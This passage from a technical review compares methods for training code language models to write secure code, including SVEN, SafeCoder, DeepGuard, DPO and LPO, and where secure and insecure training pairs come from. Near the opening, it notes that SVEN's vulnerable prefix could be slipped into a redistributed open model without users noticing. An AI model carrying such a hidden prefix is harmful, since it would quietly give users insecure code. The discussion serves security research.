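He and Vechev intended the vulnerable prefix to test how insecure a model can become. They warn that somebody could also build it into an open model and redistribute that model, and users might not notice because its code would still work about as often as before.

The secure prefix lowered CodeGen-2.7B's pass@1 from 14.0 to 11.7 percent on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems with functional tests. That is a loss of about a sixth of the problems the model could solve on the first attempt, though He and Vechev call such losses slight. With 100 attempts, the difference almost disappears, at 41.6 against 41.0 percent. HumanEval has no security tasks, so these scores don't show whether the programs that passed CodeQL's checks did what the prompt asked.

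The ablations, in which He and Vechev removed or varied one part at a time, support the design:

- Raising the weight of the contrastive term above 4 damaged working code without much benefit to security.
- A KL weight above 1.6 preserved working code but held back the security gains.
- Treating every token as changed gave the weakest security control of all the masks.
- Replacing the prefix with the comment "The following code is secure" had no effect on security.
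- Fine-tuning the whole model with such comments also failed to control security, and it ruined the model's ability to write working code.

### Pushing down insecure tokens

He and Vechev built SVEN for models that complete unfinished code. He, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, moved the security training into instruction tuning, the supervised fine-tuning that assistants go through. Their method, SafeCoder, mixes secure/insecure pairs with ordinary instruction data in a single training run. An ordinary example gets the usual loss. A security example, with its instruction *i*, gets one loss for the secure program *s* and another for the vulnerable program *v*:

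$$\mathcal{L}_{sec}=-\sum_t m_t^{s}\log P(s_t\mid s_{<t},i)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{vul}=-\sum_t m_t^{v}\log\big(1-P(v_t\mid v_{<t},i)\big)$$

The loss on the vulnerable program is an unlikelihood loss, which falls as the model becomes less likely to produce a token. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) introduced this loss. Researchers first used it to reduce repetition by lowering the probability of tokens that had already appeared in the text, as *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) explains. SafeCoder applies it to tokens that make a program insecure.

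At the point in `html_content` where the model assigns a probability of 0.70 to `await` and 0.02 to `markupsafe`, the secure loss is 3.91 and the unlikelihood loss is 1.20. If training changes these probabilities to 0.20 and 0.60, the secure loss falls to 0.51 and the unlikelihood loss to 0.22.

The unlikelihood loss acts mainly on mistakes the model is likely to make. It pushes down a token's logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) with a strength equal to the token's probability. The push on `await` is therefore 0.70 at first, but would be only 0.01 if the model gave `await` a 1% probability. SVEN's contrastive term, however, keeps pushing on even a rare token as long as the two prefixes give it similar probabilities.

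The loss on the secure program specifically raises the probability of `markupsafe`. Lowering the probability of `await` is not enough by itself to produce the escaping call. If training removed `await` altogether and the remaining tokens kept their proportions, `markupsafe` would rise only from 0.02 to about 0.07, and the other 93 percent would go to tokens that may be no safer.

SafeCoder finds the changed tokens by comparing the two token sequences, but the fix to `html_content` removes no code. The mask includes `await` only because many tokenizers store the space before a word as part of the token, so `await` after an equals sign differs from `await` after a bracket. With another tokenizer, the unlikelihood loss could have no token to act on. It usually has none when a fix inserts a whole new line, such as a missing check. SVEN can still compare its two prefixes on the inserted check.

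The unlikelihood loss suits fixes that replace one piece of code with another. He and colleagues illustrate their method with a function that creates an encryption key. The fix changes the key length from 1024 to 2048 bits, so the loss has a clear target in the vulnerable value, 1024.

They trained six open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on 60 tasks, again using CodeQL to assess security. Compared with ordinary instruction tuning, SafeCoder raised the security rate by 21 to 30 points, to around 90 percent for every model. He and colleagues describe this as security "for free", but HumanEval pass@1 fell by 0.9 to 2.7 points for all six models. On MBPP, another set of programming problems, four models stayed about level, one lost 2.7 points and one gained 5.6, so any loss of general ability was small.

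The ablations cover two models, one specialized for code and one for general use.

| Training | Security rate, StarCoder-1B | Security rate, Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full SafeCoder | 92.1% | 90.9% |
| Without the unlikelihood loss | 87.0% | 79.0% |
| Without masks | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| With SVEN's pairs only | 74.1% | 69.2% |

Penalizing insecure code improves security beyond what training on secure examples alone achieves. Removing the unlikelihood loss, which applies this penalty, lowers security by 5.1 points for StarCoder-1B and, going by the scores in the paper's table, by 11.9 points for Phi-2. The paper's text gives 10.6 for Phi-2, but that number matches the row for masks, so it is probably a slip.

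The extra pairs had the largest effect, 18 to 22 points, partly because 42 of the 60 tasks covered the weaknesses and languages in those pairs.

He and colleagues also compared SafeCoder with SVEN on equal data. Depending on the weight of the KL term, SVEN could improve security or preserve HumanEval scores, but it did not achieve the best of both at any of eight settings. SafeCoder did well on both. The "SVEN" in this comparison was a new implementation that changed all the model's weights, had no prefixes and replaced the contrastive term with SafeCoder's unlikelihood loss. Because the two methods shared the same security losses, the comparison shows that mixing security examples into instruction tuning worked better than correcting a finished model while holding it near its old behavior. It does not show that unlikelihood works better than SVEN's original contrast between prefixes.

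SafeCoder changes the model's weights, which users cannot undo as easily as they can detach a prefix. It also needs a separate training run for each new model family, as *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) points out. The same paper describes GoodVibe, a later method that updates only the neurons most closely linked to security, to reduce interference with the model's other abilities.

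### Security scores from several layers

SVEN and SafeCoder both compute their training losses from the model's output probabilities. *DEEPGUARD* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this wastes information. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each computing a new vector for every token. The last layer's vectors are used to predict the next token, so they may separate secure from vulnerable code less clearly than those in earlier layers.

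To test this, Huang and colleagues trained a linear probe on each layer to recognize vulnerable code. In Seed-Coder-8B, which has 32 layers, the probe's confidence peaked at 0.9995 in layer 9 and fell to 0.857 by the last layer. Confidence also declined in three of the other four models, including Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, where it fell from 0.89 to 0.33, but it did not decline in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

DeepGuard takes each token's vectors from the last four layers and combines them, giving more weight to the layers that appear most informative for that token. A small network, the security analyzer, then gives every token a score between 0 and 1. The program's score *s̄* is the average over its tokens, and a margin loss compares the two versions:

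$$\mathcal{L}_{margin}=\max\big(0,\ \Delta-(\bar s_{secure}-\bar s_{vuln})\big)$$

The loss is zero once the secure version's score exceeds the vulnerable version's by at least the margin Δ. With a margin of 0.5, the loss is 0.48 if the fixed `html_content` scores 0.52 and the vulnerable one 0.50. If training moves the scores to 0.85 and 0.30, the loss is zero.

The margin loss compares the analyzer's scores, not the probabilities of the code, so it can reach zero while the model still gives `markupsafe` a probability of 0.02. DeepGuard therefore adds the usual training loss on the secure program and a KL term that keeps the model near its original probabilities. Neither term uses a mask. Training updates the analyzer and LoRA modules, which are small sets of weights added to the model while its original weights stay frozen.

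DeepGuard also adjusts token probabilities while the model generates code. During training, it keeps a table of token values, raising a token's value when it appears in secure examples and lowering it when it appears in vulnerable ones. In the final table, `NULL` has a value of 0.99 and `subprocess` 0.75, while `format`, which programmers often use to build injectable commands, has −1.00. The analyzer scores each user prompt, and DeepGuard adds the table's values to the model's logits, giving them more weight if the prompt looks risky. With a prompt score of 0.4, the logit of `format` drops by 0.6, which cuts its odds by almost half at every step.

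Huang and colleagues tested five models on the CodeGuard+ benchmark, using unit tests to check function and CodeQL to check security. They report that DeepGuard raises secure-pass@1 over SVEN by a relative average of 11.9 percent, or about 7.8 percentage points. The table shows these results alongside the decline in the probe's confidence.

| Model | Decline by the last layer | Secure-pass@1, untrained | SVEN | DeepGuard |
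|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 62.6% | 69.6% | 70.5% | 80.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 31.0% | 68.8% | 68.1% | 70.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 24.6% | 57.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 14.2% | 61.8% | 74.2% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0% | 61.9% | 61.1% | 73.4% |

The decline does not fit the results well as an explanation for DeepGuard's advantage. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B should benefit least under this explanation, but it has the largest gain over SVEN, 20 percent. DeepGuard also uses only the last four layers. In the four models with a decline, the probe's confidence peaks well before those layers, so DeepGuard never uses the layer where the signal is clearest. Fu and colleagues' constrained decoding, which needs no training, also beat DeepGuard on both DeepSeek models.

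A more serious doubt is that, on Seed-Coder-8B, the new weights alone brought no gain in secure working code. When Huang and colleagues switched off only the logit adjustment, which uses the table of token values to steer the output, secure-pass@1 fell from 80.7 to 61.5 percent, about the same as the untrained model's 61.8. The margin loss still matters indirectly, because it trains the analyzer that sets the strength of the steering. In another ablation, reading only the last layer lowered secure-pass@1 to 73.8 percent, which supports the use of several layers.

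The steering also affects programs with no security issue. On HumanEval, Seed-Coder-8B solved 77.4 percent of problems before training, 79.6 percent with the new weights alone and 72.1 percent with the new weights and steering. A developer can switch the steering off for ordinary work, but on this model doing so loses the security gain.

### Flaws outside the edited tokens

SVEN and SafeCoder use masks based on the assumption that only the edited tokens determine whether a program is secure. DeepGuard has no masks but relies on the same pairs. A model reads from left to right, so every token before the first edit has the same internal vectors in both versions, and any contrast must come from the edit and the tokens after it.

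The ablations support masking. In the pairs that He and colleagues collected for SafeCoder, the changed tokens make up about 9 percent of a program. Without masks, the two losses would conflict on the unchanged tokens. One would raise the probability of `return markdown(content)` in the secure version while the other lowered it in the vulnerable version.

*Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026) also gives little weight to the tokens that vulnerable and fixed code share. It trains separate secure and vulnerable copies of a model and uses the difference between their parameters to steer the original. Training still needs to give some weight to the unchanged code. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) found that training on the edited tokens alone produced code that would not parse, which analyzers can mistake for secure code.

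Missing checks are harder for this approach. *VULPO* (2025) describes a flaw in the Linux kernel, CVE-2025-21982, in which a function calls `devm_kasprintf()` to build a text string and uses the result without checking it. If memory runs out, the call can return a null pointer, an address that points to nothing. The evidence for this is in another function that `devm_kasprintf()` calls, not in the calling function. Qwen3-4B consistently classified such code as safe when given only the calling function, but detected the flaw when also given the code that the call runs.

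A pair made from this fix would contain the caller with and without the check. SVEN's mask would cover the new check, and training could teach the model to add one after `devm_kasprintf()`. That is useful, but the pair doesn't show why the result may be null. For an unfamiliar function that can fail in the same way, the model would have to generalize from the checks it learned or infer from the surrounding code that the result may be null.

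In another case the fix and the damage are in different functions. *On the Effectiveness of Function-Level Vulnerability Detectors for Inter-Procedural Vulnerabilities* (2024) describes a flaw in ext4, a Linux file system. A check is missing from `ext4_check_descriptors`, and after that function returns, `ext4_fill_super` writes out of bounds. A training pair made from the repaired function leaves out the dangerous write. `ext4_fill_super` is identical in both versions, even though its safety depends on the missing check. If a training example did include it, SVEN's mask would mark all of it as neutral, and the KL term would hold the model to its original behavior there.

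Such dependence on outside code is common. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) examined functions with confirmed vulnerabilities from widely used datasets and found none that a reader could judge without further context. Keeping only fixes that change a single function does not remove the problem. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) gives two examples of such fixes that look simple but make sense only with code outside the function.

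The assumption behind the masks is therefore true in a limited sense. The edit accounts for the whole difference in security between two otherwise identical programs, but its effect depends on the code around it. In `html_content`, the unchanged call to `markdown` makes unescaped text dangerous. The function would be safe without the fix if every caller had already escaped the text.

Whether the original function was exploitable matters less when training a model to write code than when training it to detect flaws. Unnecessary pointer checks do little harm, so a model can often learn to add them even from examples where it's unclear whether the original was exploitable. Other safety habits can cause bugs when they aren't needed. For example, if a caller has already escaped the text and passes it on as an ordinary string, a second call to `markupsafe.escape` will show visitors codes such as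 `&#39;` in place of punctuation.

The published tests provide little evidence about these cases because they use short completions in which the flaw is visible in one function or program. He and Vechev dropped one task because the prompt led to the flaw. The prompt ended with a memory allocation and a comment with the instruction to set a field to zero, and the models always did so without checking whether the allocation had succeeded. Unfinished code in a real project can lead a model to write flawed code in the same way.

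## Direct preference optimization and the problem of small edits

Researchers designed SVEN, SafeCoder and DeepGuard specifically for secure code, but direct preference optimization (DPO) is a general method that developers mostly use to make assistants' answers more helpful. Each training example consists of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one, so the fixed and vulnerable versions of `html_content` can serve as the preferred and rejected answers without changing the method. Security fixes are difficult for DPO because they often change only a few tokens, while DPO compares whole answers.

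### From a reward to a loss

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023 as a shorter route to the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a reward model gives each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*). Developers then train the policy π to maximize the expected score, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{ref}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

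The policy is the model being trained, and the reference model is a frozen copy of it from before training. β is the penalty for each unit of KL divergence between them.

This objective has an exact solution. Its two terms combine into −β KL(π‖π\*) + β log *Z*(*x*), where

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

and *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to one. KL divergence is zero only between identical distributions, so π\* is the best policy. Solving for the reward gives

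$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute *Z*(*x*), which is a sum over every possible answer, but it is the same for all answers to one prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so *Z*(*x*) cancels. Replacing π\* with the policy in training then gives the DPO loss for a preferred answer *y*⁺ and a rejected answer *y*⁻:

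$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*z*). The developer needs no reward model and does not have to generate any programs during training.

A small β allows the policy to move further from the reference model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi et al., 2024) gives a formula for how far perfect training would move it. If a share *a* of reviewers prefers one answer, the ratio of its probability to the other answer's is multiplied by (*a*/(1 − *a*))^(1/β). DeepSeek-Coder originally gave the vulnerable NumPy code 135 times the probability of the patched code. If nine in ten reviewers prefer the patched code, perfect training with β = 1 would multiply its relative probability by 9, leaving the vulnerable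 code 15 times as likely. With β = 0.1, the multiplier would be 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion.

Each security pair usually has one label, with no record of how many reviewers preferred each version. If the label is certain, the optimal ratio of the preferred version's probability to the rejected version's is infinite for any β. How far the model moves then depends on when the developer stops training.

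### The NumPy pair under DPO

Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.693, whichever version the model favors. In the NumPy pair, the vulnerable code starts with a log-probability 4.91 higher than the secure code, so training must shift the difference by that much just to make the two versions equally likely.

| Shift toward the patched version | DPO loss with β = 0.1 | Likelier version |
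|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | Vulnerable, 135 times |
| 3 | 0.554 | Vulnerable, 7 times |
| 4.91 | 0.477 | Neither |
| 10 | 0.313 | Patched, 162 times |

Chen and colleagues prove the general rule that if the reference model's log-probability is higher by *c* for the rejected answer than for the preferred one, the trained model ranks the two correctly only when the loss is at or below −log σ(β*c*). For the NumPy pair, this threshold is 0.477, which training can plausibly reach.

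Many security pairs have a much larger gap because their patches are longer. Melo and colleagues measured an average Bradley-Terry loss of about 50 for the larger CodeLlama, which corresponds to a gap of about 50. With β = 0.1, the DPO loss on such a pair would have to fall to 0.007 before the two versions became equally likely. The push on a pair is proportional to one minus the value of σ in the loss, so it weakens as the loss falls. When the two versions become equally likely, the push still has 76 percent of its initial strength for the NumPy pair, but only about 1 percent for a pair with a gap of 50.

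DPO rarely corrects a wrong ranking. Chen and colleagues trained three models on Anthropic's dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers. In the run they describe in most detail, which used a 2.8-billion-parameter model, DPO had corrected fewer than 10 percent of the initially wrong rankings by the time the loss on held-out data was lowest. The loss fell mainly because DPO widened the gap between answers in pairs that the model already ranked correctly. The hardest pairs to correct were substantially longer than the easy ones.

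This matters less for secure code than it may seem, because a model can start to write bounds checks more often while still giving one particular text without the check a higher probability than the same text with it. Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality either. They found that early in training it rose along with the win rate, which is how often a judge prefers a model's answers to another's. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

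### When both versions become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. If training lowers the log-probability of the patched NumPy code by 5 and that of the vulnerable code by 10, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.474. The patched code becomes slightly more likely than the vulnerable code, but 148 times less likely than it was before training.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement, where the average log-probability of the preferred answers falls along with the loss. They treat it as related to the ranking problem but distinct. The lost probability has to go to other answers. For the NumPy function, it could go to a version that has the same early check with a different error message, which would be harmless, or to one with no check at all. The DPO loss would be the same in both cases.

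Razin and colleagues produced the effect with single-token answers by training a small model, OLMo-1B, on one prompt to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most. In a larger test, they tried to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse more unsafe requests. The model wrote two answers to each request, and DPO trained it to prefer the better one, with any refusal ranked above any compliant answer. For more than 70 percent of the requests, both answers were refusals. DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training requests from 74.4 to 33.4 percent.

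To explain this, Razin and colleagues looked at the vectors that a model computes as it reads an answer. A model predicts each next token by comparing its current internal vector with a fixed output vector for every token. "No" and "Never" have similar output vectors, so making "Never" less likely also makes "No" less likely. Raising "No" while lowering "Never" leaves only the difference between their vectors, and a token that lies in that direction can become more likely even if it means the opposite of "No".

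A fix that lengthens an encryption key from 1024 to 2048 bits could have the same problem. The two values are similar tokens in the same place, and the loss has no term that stops a third value from gaining most of the probability. This is an extrapolation, because Razin and colleagues did not test code.

For longer answers, they derived the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If *H*⁺ and *H*⁻ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the preferred and rejected answers, the score is

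$$\text{CHES}=\langle H^+,H^-\rangle-\|H^+\|^2$$

A higher score predicts more displacement. Razin and colleagues tested this prediction by training on groups of 512 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, with scores that differed between groups. The preferred answers lost more log-probability in groups with higher scores, in exactly the predicted order, and became more likely in low-scoring groups.

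The number of text edits between the two answers did not predict displacement, although earlier work had suggested that it would. A small difference in characters is therefore not enough to put near-identical programs at risk. Under the formula, two identical programs have a score of zero. A patch that adds many tokens usually has a score well below zero, because the vectors for different parts of a text tend to point in similar directions. A patch that only replaces a token or two has a score close to zero. If the theory carries over to code, small replacements are at greater risk than fixes that insert a long check.

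Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025) observed displacement on code in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*. They trained small DeepSeek and Qwen code models on 2,500 pairs about correctness and efficiency, not security, and tracked the log-probabilities of 500 of the pairs. DPO made both the preferred and the rejected programs less likely, even when it followed supervised fine-tuning. The lost probability went to the output that was already most likely. In security training, that output could contain the same insecure pattern as the rejected example, written slightly differently.

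Several remedies exist:

- **Add the usual training loss on the preferred answer.** In the refusal experiment, this prevented the fall in refusals.
- **Remove the pairs with the highest CHES scores.** Razin and colleagues used a version adjusted for length and kept only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest scores. This raised refusals by more than the added loss did. Keeping up to 15 percent also worked, but with more than that the refusal rate fell again.
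- **Choose answers that differ more.** On a set of more varied answers with human labels, DPO made the preferred answers likelier.
- **Change the mix of losses during training.** Yin and colleagues propose Adaptive Preference Optimization (APO), which gives the DPO loss a weight of α and the supervised loss a weight of 1 − α, where α is one divided by the preferred answer's perplexity. DeepSeek-Coder's perplexity on the patched NumPy code is 5.11, so the DPO loss would start with a weight of only 0.20. APO raised the preferred programs' probability in both of the tests that tracked it.

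Filtering out similar pairs and using more varied answers are both poorly suited to security. If the two programs in a pair also differ in style, length or choice of library, the label no longer shows which difference made one of them secure. Near-identical pairs isolate the flaw, but a similarity filter may discard them.

### Shared tokens before and after the edit

In DPO, tokens that the secure and insecure versions of a program share before their first difference have no effect on training. Each has the same text before it in both versions, so the policy assigns it the same probability in both, and so does the reference model. Its contributions to the loss then cancel exactly. In `html_content`, this removes everything up to `content =`. The common objection that the few tokens that decide whether a program is secure are diluted by the many that do not is therefore only partly correct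 for DPO.

Shared tokens after the first difference don't cancel in the DPO loss. The line `return markdown(content) if content else ''` appears in both versions, but it follows an escaping call in one and a plain `await` in the other, so its tokens have different probabilities. Training can reduce the loss by making this line more likely after the safe code and less likely after the unsafe code.

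Suppose the shared ending has 30 tokens, and the difference in log-probability between the two versions shifts by 0.1 in the right direction for each token, or 3 in total. Raising the probability of `markupsafe` after `content =` from 0.02 to 0.40 would shift the total by the same amount, but only this second change makes the model more likely to escape the text. The changes to the ending mostly affect what the model writes after it has chosen the safe or the unsafe call.

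SimPO, a variant of DPO, has no reference model and divides each answer's log-probability by the answer's length. The shared opening therefore cancels only if both programs have the same length. Suppose the vulnerable program has 100 tokens and the patched one has 140. A token in the shared opening then counts for 1/140 in the preferred average and 1/100 in the rejected one. SimPO increases the preferred average relative to the rejected one, so on balance it pushes the shared token's probability down. This push is 40 percent as strong as the upward push on a token that the patch added.

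### Localized preference optimization

*Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* addresses both problems with masks, as SVEN and SafeCoder do. Its method, Localized Preference Optimization (LPO), modifies the SimPO loss, not the DPO loss, so it has no reference model. The masks *m*⁺ and *m*⁻ mark the tokens that differ between the secure and vulnerable programs, and the comparison uses only those tokens:

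$$\Delta=\frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\sum_t m_t^+\log\pi(y_t^+\mid\cdot)-\frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\sum_t m_t^-\log\pi(y_t^-\mid\cdot)$$

The dot stands for the prompt and all earlier tokens, and |*y*| is the length of the answer. The full loss adds a supervised term for the unmarked tokens of the secure answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{LPO}=-\log\sigma(\Delta-\gamma)-\alpha\sum_t(1-m_t^+)\log\pi(y_t^+\mid\cdot)$$

γ is a target for the difference. The experiments used β = 10, γ = 5.4 and α = 0.05.

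With these settings, the push on a small edit hardly weakens during training. Suppose both programs have 100 tokens and the fix replaces one token. When the secure token is 22,000 times as likely as the insecure one, Δ is only 1, far below the target of 5.4, and the push has lost about 1 percent of its initial strength. This may help explain why training on the marked tokens alone broke the models' code, and why LPO needs the supervised term.

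However, that term does not cover the marked tokens. LPO still only compares the probabilities of the secure and insecure edits, so both could fall, as they can under DPO. SafeCoder avoids this by raising the probability of the secure tokens directly.

Before LPO, a supervised stage trains the models to write a security explanation followed by the secure program. The explanation includes the CWE number, a description of the weakness, and what makes one version secure and the other insecure. In the LPO stage the same explanation precedes both programs, so the mask excludes it. Both stages use DiSCo, a set of about 10,000 synthetic Python pairs.

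The paper trained four models with 2.7 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on four security benchmarks. The analyzers CodeQL and Bandit checked every program that parsed, and a program counted as insecure if it triggered any warning, even for a weakness that the task did not target. The table gives the share of insecure programs on one of the benchmarks, SecurityEval.

| Model | Untrained | Supervised stage | DPO | SimPO | LPO |
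|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 56.0% | 29.3% | 27.5% | 28.8% | 20.9% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 55.6% | 31.1% | 29.9% | 32.9% | 15.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 54.6% | 27.4% | 27.8% | 27.6% | 14.7% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 56.3% | 31.6% | 31.8% | 32.0% | 11.4% |

Supervised training on the secure programs and explanations almost halved the share of insecure code, and plain DPO lowered it by only another 0.3 percentage points on average. DPO did better than the supervised stage in eight of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, worse in six and the same in two. LPO lowered the share by 13 points on average and raised it in only one case, from 64.3 to 73.9 percent for Phi-2 on the Asleep benchmark.

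Removing one part of the method at a time shows that the masks account for nearly all of this gain. These are the results for StarCoder2:

| Training | Insecure programs, SecurityEval | pass@1, HumanEvalX |
|---|---|---|
| Full LPO | 11.4% | 38.9% |
| Without masks | 32.0% | 38.3% |
| Without the supervised term in the loss | 8.0% | 27.4% |
| Without the security explanation | 12.2% | 18.8% |
| Without the supervised stage | 12.1% | 35.5% |
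| Supervised stage only | 31.6% | 38.2% |

Removing the security explanation raised the share of insecure programs by less than one percentage point but halved the number of ordinary programming problems the model solved. The version without the supervised term produced the fewest insecure programs but solved far fewer problems than full LPO, so choosing a model only by the analyzer's count of insecure programs would have selected a worse one.

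Full LPO also had drawbacks. Compared with the supervised stage, it raised pass@1 on HumanEvalX by less than a point for three models but lowered it from 37.1 to 28.7 percent for Mistral. On MBXP, the other programming benchmark, it lowered pass@1 for all four models, by 0.3 to 3.5 points. The paper also found that preference training sometimes made programs needlessly complicated, for example by adding extra error handling.

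The security and programming scores come from different tasks, so they don't measure the share of programs that are both secure and working. CodeQL and Bandit also helped correct the secure programs in the training data, so models may have learned to avoid the patterns these tools flag. The masks clearly made a large difference to the number of warnings, but only an exploit test would show how many vulnerabilities they removed.

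### Supervised fine-tuning, DPO or both

Yin and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO on the same security data. They created 3,145 pairs by inserting vulnerabilities into correct solutions to programming problems, using a method from an earlier project, ProSec. They trained six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and measured the security rate on the CyberSec benchmark.

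| Model | Untrained | DPO | Supervised | Supervised, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 77.4% | 80.9% | 90.3% | 91.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 71.7% | 73.3% | 85.7% | 86.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 72.1% | 72.7% | 84.9% | 84.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 75.3% | 76.6% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 70.2% | 71.9% | 86.8% | 86.4% |
| Magicoder 6.7B | 71.2% | 72.4% | 84.2% | 85.1% |

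Supervised training raised the security rate by an average of 13.8 points, and DPO alone by 1.7. Adding DPO after supervised training helped three models and hurt three, for an average gain of 0.2 points.

Weak hashing (CWE-328) may be an exception. Across the six models, DPO after supervised training raised the share of secure code for this weakness from 91 to 94 percent. The fix can be as simple as naming a stronger hash function. For the other four weaknesses in the breakdown, the share changed by about one percentage point or less. Yin and colleagues do not consider the overall differences significant.

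They explain the result by dividing coding goals into two groups. Tests can confirm that code is correct or secure, so for those goals it is enough to train the model to imitate a confirmed answer. For efficiency, a better program than the best known one may exist, and DPO may help the model find it by moving probability away from the examples. Their efficiency results partly support this, since supervised training followed by DPO often produced the most efficient code.

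The explanation fits security less well. A secure program can take many forms, and a model that learns to imitate one of them may still give considerable probability to insecure ones. Yin and colleagues also give an example of how DPO can fail. Of three possible answers, the preferred one has a probability of 0.3, the rejected one 0.2 and the third 0.5. A policy that gives them 0.2, 0 and 0.8 has a DPO loss of zero, although the preferred answer has become less likely. If the rejected and third answers are both insecure, the probability of insecure code rises from 70 to 80 percent. This is an argument against a loss that only compares two answers, but it doesn't show that information about rejected programs is useless.

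In *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM*, Sivapiran and Uddin (2026) run a broader comparison, but they measure only correctness, speed and five aspects of code quality, such as readability and style. They introduce the subject with an example of safe password storage but do not test security. Sivapiran's master's thesis, *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2026), includes the same experiments and tests security only for a prompting method that leaves the model's weights unchanged. The results are therefore evidence of what DPO adds to supervised training in general, not of its effect on security.

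Sivapiran and Uddin studied five base models and their instruction-tuned versions. For each base model, they generated roughly 33,000 to 70,000 pairs for correctness and a similar number for quality. A correctness pair has one program that passed its tests and one that failed. They first trained each model on the preferred programs with supervised learning, then applied DPO or BoNBoN, which trains on the best of several answers and contrasts it with the worst. The table shows the results for the instruction-tuned models with DPO. Another language model scored quality from 0 to 10.

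| Model | HumanEval pass@1: start, supervised, then DPO | Quality: start, supervised, then DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 85.4%, 86.0%, 85.4% | 7.59, 7.58, 7.58 |
| Llama-3-8B | 61.0%, 57.9%, 56.1% | 5.42, 5.15, 6.53 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 39.0%, 40.9%, 37.2% | 0.60, 0.40, 0.44 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 66.5%, 62.2%, 66.5% | 3.35, 3.34, 3.32 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 72.0%, 73.8%, 73.2% | 6.19, 6.26, 6.20 |

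DPO improved Llama-3-8B's quality score by 1.4 points over supervised training but changed the other four models' scores by less than 0.1. On HumanEval, it undid some or all of the gain from supervised training in three models and recovered a loss from supervised training in one. Base models sometimes benefited more. Llama-3-8B without instruction tuning rose from 37.2 to 47.0 percent on HumanEval with supervised training and to 53.0 percent with DPO. Sivapiran and Uddin conclude that training on preferences improves code quality more reliably than correctness, but the results in this table depend heavily on one model.

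Sivapiran and Uddin find that the value of DPO varies with the model and the goal, while Yin and colleagues find that it has almost none for security. The two studies don't contradict each other on security, because only Yin and colleagues measured it. Their conclusion that supervised training is enough for security conflicts more sharply with *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding*. That paper also found that plain DPO adds almost nothing after supervised training, but LPO then removed many more of the remaining warnings.

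The vulnerable programs therefore seem to contain a useful signal that plain DPO fails to extract. The SimPO result supports this, because SimPO used the same pairs without masks and did no better than supervised training. But the evidence comes from one synthetic dataset and from analyzer warnings, and the paper did not add masks to DPO. Repeating Yin and colleagues' experiment with masked DPO, and testing the resulting programs with real attacks, would show whether their negative result came from comparing whole programs or from having nothing left to learn from the pairs.

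## Where the pairs of secure and insecure code come from

Contrastive training and DPO both depend on correct labels. Training shifts probability toward the program marked "secure" even if that program still has a flaw or differs from its partner only in a renamed function. Researchers have taken pairs from programmers' fixes, from mistakes that the model makes and then repairs, and from a stronger model that writes both versions.

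### Fixes from public repositories

When a programmer commits a fix for a vulnerability, the project's history contains the code from before and after the fix. Jingxuan He and Martin Vechev started from three collections of such commits. CrossVul and Big-Vul contain commits found through CVE records, while VUDENC contains GitHub commits whose messages include words that suggest a security fix.

Many of the commits were useless as training pairs. VUDENC listed one as a fix for path traversal (CWE-22), where a visitor reaches files outside the permitted folder, because its message contained "path" and "fix", but the commit only renamed a directory. Another commit repaired a vulnerability but also reorganized unrelated code. A third was a real fix in the network tool tcpdump but relied on a bounds check that exists only in that program, so a model could not use it anywhere else.

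He and Vechev removed such cases by hand, which left 803 pairs covering nine weaknesses. Of the 1,606 programs, 760 are in Python and 846 in C or C++. A quarter of the programs concern SQL injection, and these average 18 lines, while those with out-of-bounds writes average 199.

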